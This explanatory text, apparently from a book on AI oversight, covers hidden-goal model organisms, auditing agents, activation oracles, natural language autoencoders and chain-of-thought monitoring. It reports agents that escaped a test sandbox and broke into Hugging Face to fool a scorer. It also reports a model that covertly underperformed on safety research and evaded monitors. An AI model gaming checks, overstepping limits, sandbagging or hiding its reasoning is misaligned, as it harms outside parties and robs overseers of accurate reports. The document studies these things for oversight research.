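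Their second objection is that the optimiser would be unnecessary. To imitate people well, the network must contain another part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the optimiser would only have to approve that part's answer every time, and they write that "A rock could do that." They therefore expect training to replace the optimiser with something simpler, or to use its parameters for something more useful.

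This shows why training wouldn't favour the optimiser, but not that training would remove it. Slightly changing the settings of a switch that is always fully on has almost no effect on the loss, so training may barely change the machinery behind it. The objection is also weaker if the same parameters help with both planning and imitation. Cohen and Hutter think training would still gradually remove the planner in that case, but they say this argument is not conclusive.

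Cohen and Hutter make a good case that a pure imitator of people is unlikely to develop a separate agent that seeks control. Their argument is about extinction and doesn't rule out lesser harms, since an excellent imitation of people will include lying and blackmail. It also doesn't apply to chatbots that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning. They regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as the real danger.

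### Reading an aim and finding its owner

Overseers can read traits and emotions from a language model, including some that don't appear in its text, but it is much harder to tell whose they are. The best available clues are whose turn it is to speak and, in one small model, a few features associated with the Assistant. None of this work recovers a specific aim, such as getting Kyle to cancel the replacement.

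The steering experiments are strong evidence that these states drive behaviour. The vectors also had a meaning before anybody tested them on the Assistant's behaviour, because they came from stories or from descriptions of a speaker.

Traits can carry over to very different situations, as when training on insecure code led a model to praise dictators, but emotions are more fleeting. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a state that tracks what a character feels throughout a conversation, even when the feeling isn't relevant to the next words. Their probe identified the emotion with 39% to 83% accuracy in the kinds of dialogue it was trained on, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model may instead recover the emotion from earlier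 words when it becomes relevant, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its planned rhyme.

Failing to find a bad aim in a model is only weak evidence that it has none. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on stories gave no harmful advice until a user insulted it, and *Knowingly Wrong* describes other models that behave well in general tests but not on prompts that resemble their training data. Marks and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect lie detector would detect no lie. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer most questions as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know who won, so the user gets a false impression even though neither character lies.

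## A language model trained to hide a goal

When a probe on an ordinary chatbot reads "malicious" or "desperate", nobody can look up whether the reading is right. Some researchers get around this by choosing a goal, training a model to pursue and conceal it, and having people or programs look for it without being told what it is. Because the researchers know the goal, they can count how often the search finds it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies biologists breed for experiments, and the exercise an auditing game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents these games as a way to measure how much an audit misses.

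### Planting the goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known of these models for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted a chatbot that aimed to get high scores from reward models by exploiting the models' quirks instead of helping the user. Reward models are networks that developers fit to human judgements and use to score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning.

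The model started as Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited it. It was first trained to predict text that included invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford University study. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and hide why, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. Its knowledge of the preferences therefore came purely from imitating documents, but imitation was only part of how it learned to behave this way.

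The model was trained on text describing the other five preferences but never trained to act on them, so they can be used to test what it learned. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on the other five, whereas a model whose goal is high scores should act on all 52. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran this test on a version they built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Training their model to act on some of the preferences also made it act more often on those held out of that training. Its goal may have been high scores, or it may have learned to do whatever the Oxford study listed, but either is more general than a set of habits.

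In the replication, the researchers trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, favouring the answer that catered to more of the preferences. When they instead trained it to imitate the high-scoring answers, the behaviour carried over less well to the held-out preferences. This is one comparison on one model, but it suggests that a model can copy examples of goal-directed behaviour without fully learning the goal.

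Secrecy fits the planted goal, because one of the invented preferences is for giving a chatbot very low scores if it admits that flaws in its training affect its answers. To test this secrecy, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude devise ways to get their model, a replication, to reveal the goal, sometimes by writing the start of the replication's answer. The replication often mentioned the preferences before it was trained in secrecy and almost never afterwards. Marks's team found that the original model revealed something about the preferences in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message instead of the Assistant's, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Neither method worked on the replication.

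### The first audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. Much of that success came from the training data, so it is weaker evidence for inspecting the model itself than it seems. Anyone who searches the data for "reward model" can find documents that spell out the preferences. The sparse autoencoder used in the game had also learned its features from data that included the invented documents, so it may have worked partly as an indirect way of searching them.

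Four teams are too few to compare tools, and no team can play again once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play the game many times. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and access the training data. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

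A developer that audits its own model can also search the training data. But if a goal arises unplanned, the training data may not describe it, so reading the goal from the model's activations would be more useful.

### Asking questions about activations

*LatentQA* describes a language model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations, which makes it a more flexible tool than a probe. To train it, researchers need activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. They can get these by instructing the model under study, for example, to talk like a pirate, and recording its activations in the conversation that follows. They then know from the instruction how to answer "What is the assistant's tone?"

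Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. The resulting oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. In an early layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

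new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added activation as long as h, so recordings of different strengths have a similar influence.

One test used 20 models that play the game Taboo, in which each model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracle often guesses wrong and that, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, it answers even when its confidence is low.

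The need for labels limits what oracles can learn. Researchers can label an activation "pirate" because they wrote the instruction, but nobody has activations correctly labelled with goals that models formed on their own. Training an oracle to predict nearby words needs no labels, but it encourages another shortcut. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, which an overseer could have read anyway.

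The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording questions shifted scores by up to 10%. When they asked one about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

### Translating an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that let researchers rewrite Claude's planned rhyme, needs no labelled answers. Of its two language models, the verbaliser turns an activation h into a text explanation, z, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

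L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make the result easier to interpret, researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation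 from the summary. This stage is ordinary imitation, and it brought the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. In each step, the verbaliser writes explanations of a batch of activations, and each explanation scores higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same batch by supervised training. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, much as a penalty kept VPT close to its cloned version.

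The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. Two models trained together could develop a code that only they could read, so the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. The imitation stage may have left a subtler bias, since the verbaliser was first trained to copy another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking.

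### Finding the goal without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next tried NLAs on Marks's model. For the auditor, they used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the auditor had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models. Noticing one of those behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, wasn't enough. The researchers trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the Oxford documents.

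According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other interpretability tools instead. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found explanations that described the behaviour as exploiting known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

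NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that had only the pre-training text, because those agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from post-training and spent most of their time searching the post-training data.

The wins without training data are the most relevant to oversight, but they call for caution because the NLA began as a copy of Marks's model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents. When the verbaliser received an activation about chocolate, it might have produced the study from that training rather than from the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites evidence that such tools often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model being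 examined. One could check by running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes a recipe with chocolate. If the study still appeared, it would have come from the verbaliser.

The other reason is that players could win the game by finding something closer to a belief than an intention. A model could add chocolate because it has learned that reward models supposedly score chocolate highly, or it could add chocolate out of habit and separately have information about why such habits arise. The winning explanations fit both possibilities.

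### Themes and details

NLA explanations often contain false details, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the explanations' claims against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were still related to the subject.

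The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several tokens were more likely to be true, so they give more weight to repeated claims. In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and rebuilt the activation. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

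These checks work because the original text is available for comparison. They can't verify a claim that the model is "trying to please the grader". Seeing such a claim repeated is also less reassuring, because a verbaliser that tends to describe models as scheming would repeat that mistake at every token.

The verbaliser's text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the reconstructor learned to switch them back. The reconstruction score would be the same, but every claim about cats and dogs would be false. Denamganaï proves a general version of this argument. Šekrst and Geld (2026) likewise argue, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

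Denamganaï reports that Zhang and Turner found something close to this in practice. They first trained one NLA to imitate implausible summaries and another to imitate the usual kind. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 0.68 of the variance and the second 0.70, but a language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

Denamganaï also tested how useful the explanations are to a reader. A language model was given an NLA explanation and had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set in which the other descriptions had one or two altered claims. A score of 0% means the reader did no better than it could with an irrelevant explanation, and 100% means perfect performance. The explanations scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, both open models, while the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%. Readers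 did much better when they only had to tell which of several conversations an explanation came from, which matches the earlier finding that themes are more reliable than details.

Better training can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that a language model could verify and a penalty for claims it could refute. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. They also found that longer training kept improving the reconstructions, but some information useful to auditors, such as a text's historical period, became rarer.

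### From planted goals to unplanned ones

A planted goal may be unusually easy to find. Marks's model was trained on documents that named its goal and connected the 52 preferences to a single idea. A goal that arises by accident during reinforcement learning might have no name, and the model might not represent the resulting behaviours as related.

*AuditBench* tests on a larger scale how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. Some models learned a behaviour from 40,000 invented documents that described it, and others from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess. Some models only imitated answers that gave nothing away, while others were also penalised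 for confessing.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. The table gives its overall success rate with some of these tools, which it had in addition to ordinary chat.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
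| Many answers whose opening words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a helper to generate many varied prompts and collect the results, without looking inside the model. Activation oracles and other tools that use activations helped with some models. When a model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, for instance, an agent with chat alone found it in 1 of 16 attempts and an agent with an oracle found it in 14. But two tools that don't use activations each succeeded in 15.

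Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and then imitated discreet answers, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and then been penalised for confessing. Tools that read or changed activations raised success on the first group from 40.2% to 46.9% but slightly lowered it on the penalised models.

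Success at detecting planted goals therefore carries over poorly even to goals planted in a different way. Real chatbots learn much of their behaviour from demonstrations and rewards, not from documents about their own hidden aims, so the harder cases are probably the better guide. Sheshadri and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a single behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a goal that develops over months of varied training could be more spread out. But a model with an accidental goal wouldn't have been specially trained not to confess it, so ordinary questions might reveal it.

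Studies of behaviour that wasn't deliberately trained give mixed results. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which the model invented a result and didn't admit it. Some NLA explanations described the result as fake, with phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of explanations from honest conversations included similar descriptions. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the model to invent results. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare versions of the NLA.

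*Would this change your answer?* (2026) provides a more demanding test by looking at the causes of unplanned behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a function, and renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so. A good explanation of the mistake should help someone predict the effect of that edit. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other activation-based tools gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone. The study mostly covers particular mistakes, so it doesn't directly measure how well NLAs detect goals. It is still relevant because saying that a model has a hidden goal is also a claim about why it does what it does.

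### Reading the hidden goal

The audits show that overseers can sometimes read information about a hidden goal from activations before they know what the goal is, but this depends on which token and layer they read. In Marks's model, mentions of reward-model biases appeared most often at the token that opens the Assistant's turn, and only when the NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. When NLAs read a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, their output mentioned individual preferences but not the aim behind them. An overseer who didn't already know to read the earlier layer could have listed the model's quirks and missed the reason for them.

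It is less clear whether the state that the NLA reads drives the behaviour. The five held-out preferences are good evidence that something more general than habit produced the behaviour in the replication. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when their model quoted unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which the Oxford study listed. The same feature was active on the invented documents, which suggests a common mechanism. But it also responded to chemistry terms, and activity alone doesn't establish a cause. A causal test would suppress the state that represents reward-model biases and check whether the chocolate, film and decimal-place behaviours all disappeared together. If they didn't, the state that the auditor found would represent the behaviour without causing it.

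The goal lasts in the sense that training built it into the weights, and it affects answers on many subjects. NLA explanations also mentioned it on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", where no recipe could have revealed it. To some extent, an NLA remains usable after its model is fine-tuned. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and the reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model. A developer might therefore not need a new NLA after every small update.

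An audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose again that 100 models in 1,000 have a hidden goal, and that an audit finds it in 15 of them and raises no false alarms. Of the 985 models that pass, 85 have a hidden goal, so passing lowers the risk only from 10% to 8.6%. If the audit found 42 of the 100, the rate Anthropic's combined agents achieved with access to the training data, the risk would fall to about 6%.

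Audits do better against models that don't hide their goals. In a blind test reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sample is tiny, so a method that catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight.

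An NLA can also leave out information that is present in the activation it describes. Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one answer, then removed the hint to see whether it had caused the model's choice. Given the activations from one case in which the hint had changed the answer and one in which it hadn't, a linear probe correctly distinguished the two 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Yet none of the NLA explanations, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. The probe succeeded because Denamganaï knew what to look for and had labelled examples to train it on. An overseer looking for an unknown goal would have neither that knowledge nor the examples.

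## Motives read from what GPT models write

An overseer who doesn't know what to look for in a model's activations can start with what the model writes. OpenAI's recent GPT models are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer or act. Overseers can read it without training a probe, and it often contains a plan and a reason for it, much as Chalmers's proposed log of thoughts would. It is harder to know whether the written reason produces the behaviour.

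In 2026, investigators used written reasoning to work out why hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into another company's computers. But in another case that year, a newer OpenAI model did worse work on safety research without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

### Where the written reasoning comes from

GPT models first learn to imitate text and then go through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the second stage teaches them to write a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Imitation makes the reasoning resemble the way people explain themselves, while reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning tends to come before a high score. Neither stage directly checks that the reasoning accurately describes what the network computes.

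The reasoning still affects what the model writes next, because each word becomes input for the words after it. A model that can't solve a problem in one step can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as an opportunity for oversight, since thinking out loud moves more of the relevant computation into language. It also warns that when a prompt draws reasoning out of an ordinary chatbot, that reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the chatbot's answers. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative when the model needs it for the task and training hasn't rewarded the reasoning for looking good.

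### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some found a way to leave messages for other agents, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

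OpenAI invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

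The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They took 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons each one gave, allowing more than one per agent.

| Reason found in the agent's writing | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
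| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

The agents' beliefs explain why they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained a flag. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

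OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An observer who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain the attack. This is why Ward and colleagues define intention using the agent's own beliefs. Here, the agents' written reasoning revealed a false belief that their actions alone would not have shown.

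The agents' conduct also supports METR's conclusion. In the courier test, an experimenter supplies the parcel by other means and sees whether the robot still sets off. Here the agents already had the flags and kept going, so they weren't after the flags alone. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent trying to get a passing score would have the most reason to look for another way to pass when it couldn't solve the task as intended. But agents probably worked longer on hard tasks and so had more chance to find the board, which may partly explain the 93% figure.

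### How sure METR was

METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, but called its answers preliminary. The investigators hadn't had time to inspect the labels in the table carefully. They also thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records for what they revealed about scoring. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help. The agent that first managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned only that other agents' logs might contain "novel exploration".

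OpenAI's account instead emphasizes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. What the agents wrote supports both accounts, since 89 of the 100 showed an interest in solutions or records. Either account would have justified stopping the agents, but the fixes would differ. Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have the answers and want to know how they will be graded.

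The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the agent under investigation had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to it, but couldn't rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

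The most important missing evidence was the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. With access to it, the investigators could have tested whether new agents still looked for records after being told that the scorer ignored how they obtained the flag. They also lacked readings of the model's activations, which investigators of some Claude models have used. The investigation did not cover the model's training, and some of the transcripts were unreliable.

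The finding about motive is therefore probable but not proved. The evidence that the agents held a false belief about the scorer is stronger than the evidence for the 60% figure, because they discussed that belief at length with one another and organised large projects around it.

### A warning more than a day early

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Without that system, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The new system checks the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI has extended it to training runs and tests, where its earlier monitoring was limited.

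The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what had happened and had improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised across all its other experiments, so it is hard to know how much attention the alert would have received.

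An earlier alert, on 27 June, shows why that matters. A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. A better reading of the agents' motives would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

The agents may also have been open in their reasoning because they seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read it. They put a lot of effort into deceiving the scorer, but METR found no evidence that they had shaped their reasoning to do so. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it could be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. An agent that expected somebody to read its reasoning might have written less.

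### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) began after staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles. To find out whether this was a pattern, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, compared with about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

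Someone reading the transcripts one at a time would have had little chance of noticing this. Out of every 100 items, Astra failed to complete 84 under the capabilities description and 90 under the safety description. If the safety description only turned successes into failures, it caused 6 of those 90 failures, or one in fifteen. The other 84 would have happened anyway, so a reader who saw a failure blamed on a technical obstacle would usually be right to believe it.

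Matching the tasks removes the need to judge each account. The work is equally hard under both descriptions, so a consistent difference in results has to come from the description. This has the same logic as steering, except that the researchers change the situation and leave the activations alone. It also needs many tasks. With n independent items under each description, the standard error of the gap is

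√(0.10 × 0.90/n + 0.16 × 0.84/n)

For 100 items this is 4.7 percentage points, so a gap of six points could easily be chance. For 1,000 items it is 1.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the same gap. Even then, the comparison doesn't show which failures were deliberate.

The gap does not reveal a motive either. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The doubts may have caused Astra to hold back, in which case it had something like a reason of conscience and concealed it. Or the task descriptions may have prompted both the doubts and the poor work, without the doubts causing the poor work. Suppressing whatever represents the doubts in Astra's activations, while leaving the task descriptions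 unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Imitation alone is therefore unlikely to explain it.

Breaking into a company's servers takes more reasoning than doing a job badly. An agent trying to break in has to try things, note what failed and plan the next step, and it writes much of this down. A model can do a job badly just by stopping early or choosing a worse method.

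### How much the reasoning reveals

OpenAI has tried to measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from written reasoning. In one kind of test, researchers change something in the prompt that affects the model's answer, then check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that it did. Other tests ask about the process the model followed or about some property of the result. The score is

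monitorability = share of misbehaviour caught × share of good behaviour cleared

A monitor's score is the share of misbehaviour it catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that raises an alarm every time scores zero. With these tests, OpenAI found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that watching only actions and final answers worked far less well than reading the reasoning.

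In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but by September that had changed. The system card for Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to include incriminating information. Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", even for monitors that saw everything.

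Astra is also better at controlling what it writes. Researchers measure this by giving a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, and checking whether it complies. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Claude models had more of this control than OpenAI's before Astra caught up, and Anthropic's Mythos models usually have more of it than its Opus models. A model that couldn't follow instructions about wording would have trouble hiding a motive, though the two tasks aren't the same.

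OpenAI also tested concealment by instructing Astra to evade monitors. According to Forkast, a monitor that read only the reasoning then caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without detection, and could sometimes get past its internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Researchers had asked for evasion in these tests, so the results show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. Covert underperformance on safety research is more worrying because nobody had asked for it.

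Astra doesn't seem able to hide complicated reasoning inside text about something else. When OpenAI had it secretly solve an unrelated maths problem during another task, a monitor that saw everything and was looking for irrelevant maths always detected it. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. That may be too optimistic. Notes about how a program is organised are as useful for sabotaging it as for repairing it, so a model could write out the innocent part of its reasoning and leave the rest unwritten.

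Sources disagree about the cause of the decline. Forkast connects it with recurrent depth, a design that lets a network do more computation before writing each word. OpenAI's researchers attribute it mainly to greater intelligence, and say neither the design nor training on the reasoning was responsible. If they are right, other developers should expect the same decline as their models improve, whatever design they choose.

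It also makes other evidence about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest. But if the monitors raised some of those flags based on the models' reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would also receive fewer.

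### Asking the model what is on its mind

An overseer could also ask a model about its own state. The answer is hard to check because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner life fluently whether or not the description is accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic made the answer checkable by first putting a known state into the model. He added a direction representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

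At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control runs, it never reported an injection. A positive report was therefore informative, but a denial meant little because the model missed most injections.

In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as though Claude had answered a question with an unrelated word, "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Claude's response evidently depended on something about its earlier state and not only on the text. But Claude had never chosen the word, so an overseer could get a false confession in the same way.

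Follow-up studies in 2026 tested open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that these models also detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms, and that noticing an injection and naming its content relied on largely separate mechanisms. The models could not detect injections before post-training. Training on pairs of better and worse answers could produce the ability, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning did not, so imitation alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* found that models could often tell that something was unusual without knowing what it was, and then guessed common words such as "apple".

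A model may be able to detect that something has disturbed its activations and still be unable to report why it acted. Lindsey also planted single concepts at strengths he chose, whereas a motive such as distaste for a research task would arise during ordinary work and might be spread over many activations. A model that is honest but observes its own states poorly would pose a different problem from one that could report its motive and chose not to.

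### From a stated motive to a warning

The states that GPT agents write down are the easiest to read of all the states in these cases. The Hugging Face agents stated what they were looking for before they found it, in words that another program could search. No one could have told from their instructions alone that they planned to attack an outside company. Astra's reasoning was much less useful, and researchers discovered Astra's poor work on safety research by comparing results.

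The evidence that the stated motives drove behaviour is circumstantial. Nobody changed an agent's written belief about the scorer mid-run to see whether it would leave Hugging Face alone. Still, the agents persisted after obtaining the flags, which fits the motive they described. The experiment with Astra did change behaviour, but it did so by changing the task description, and several internal states could have responded to that.

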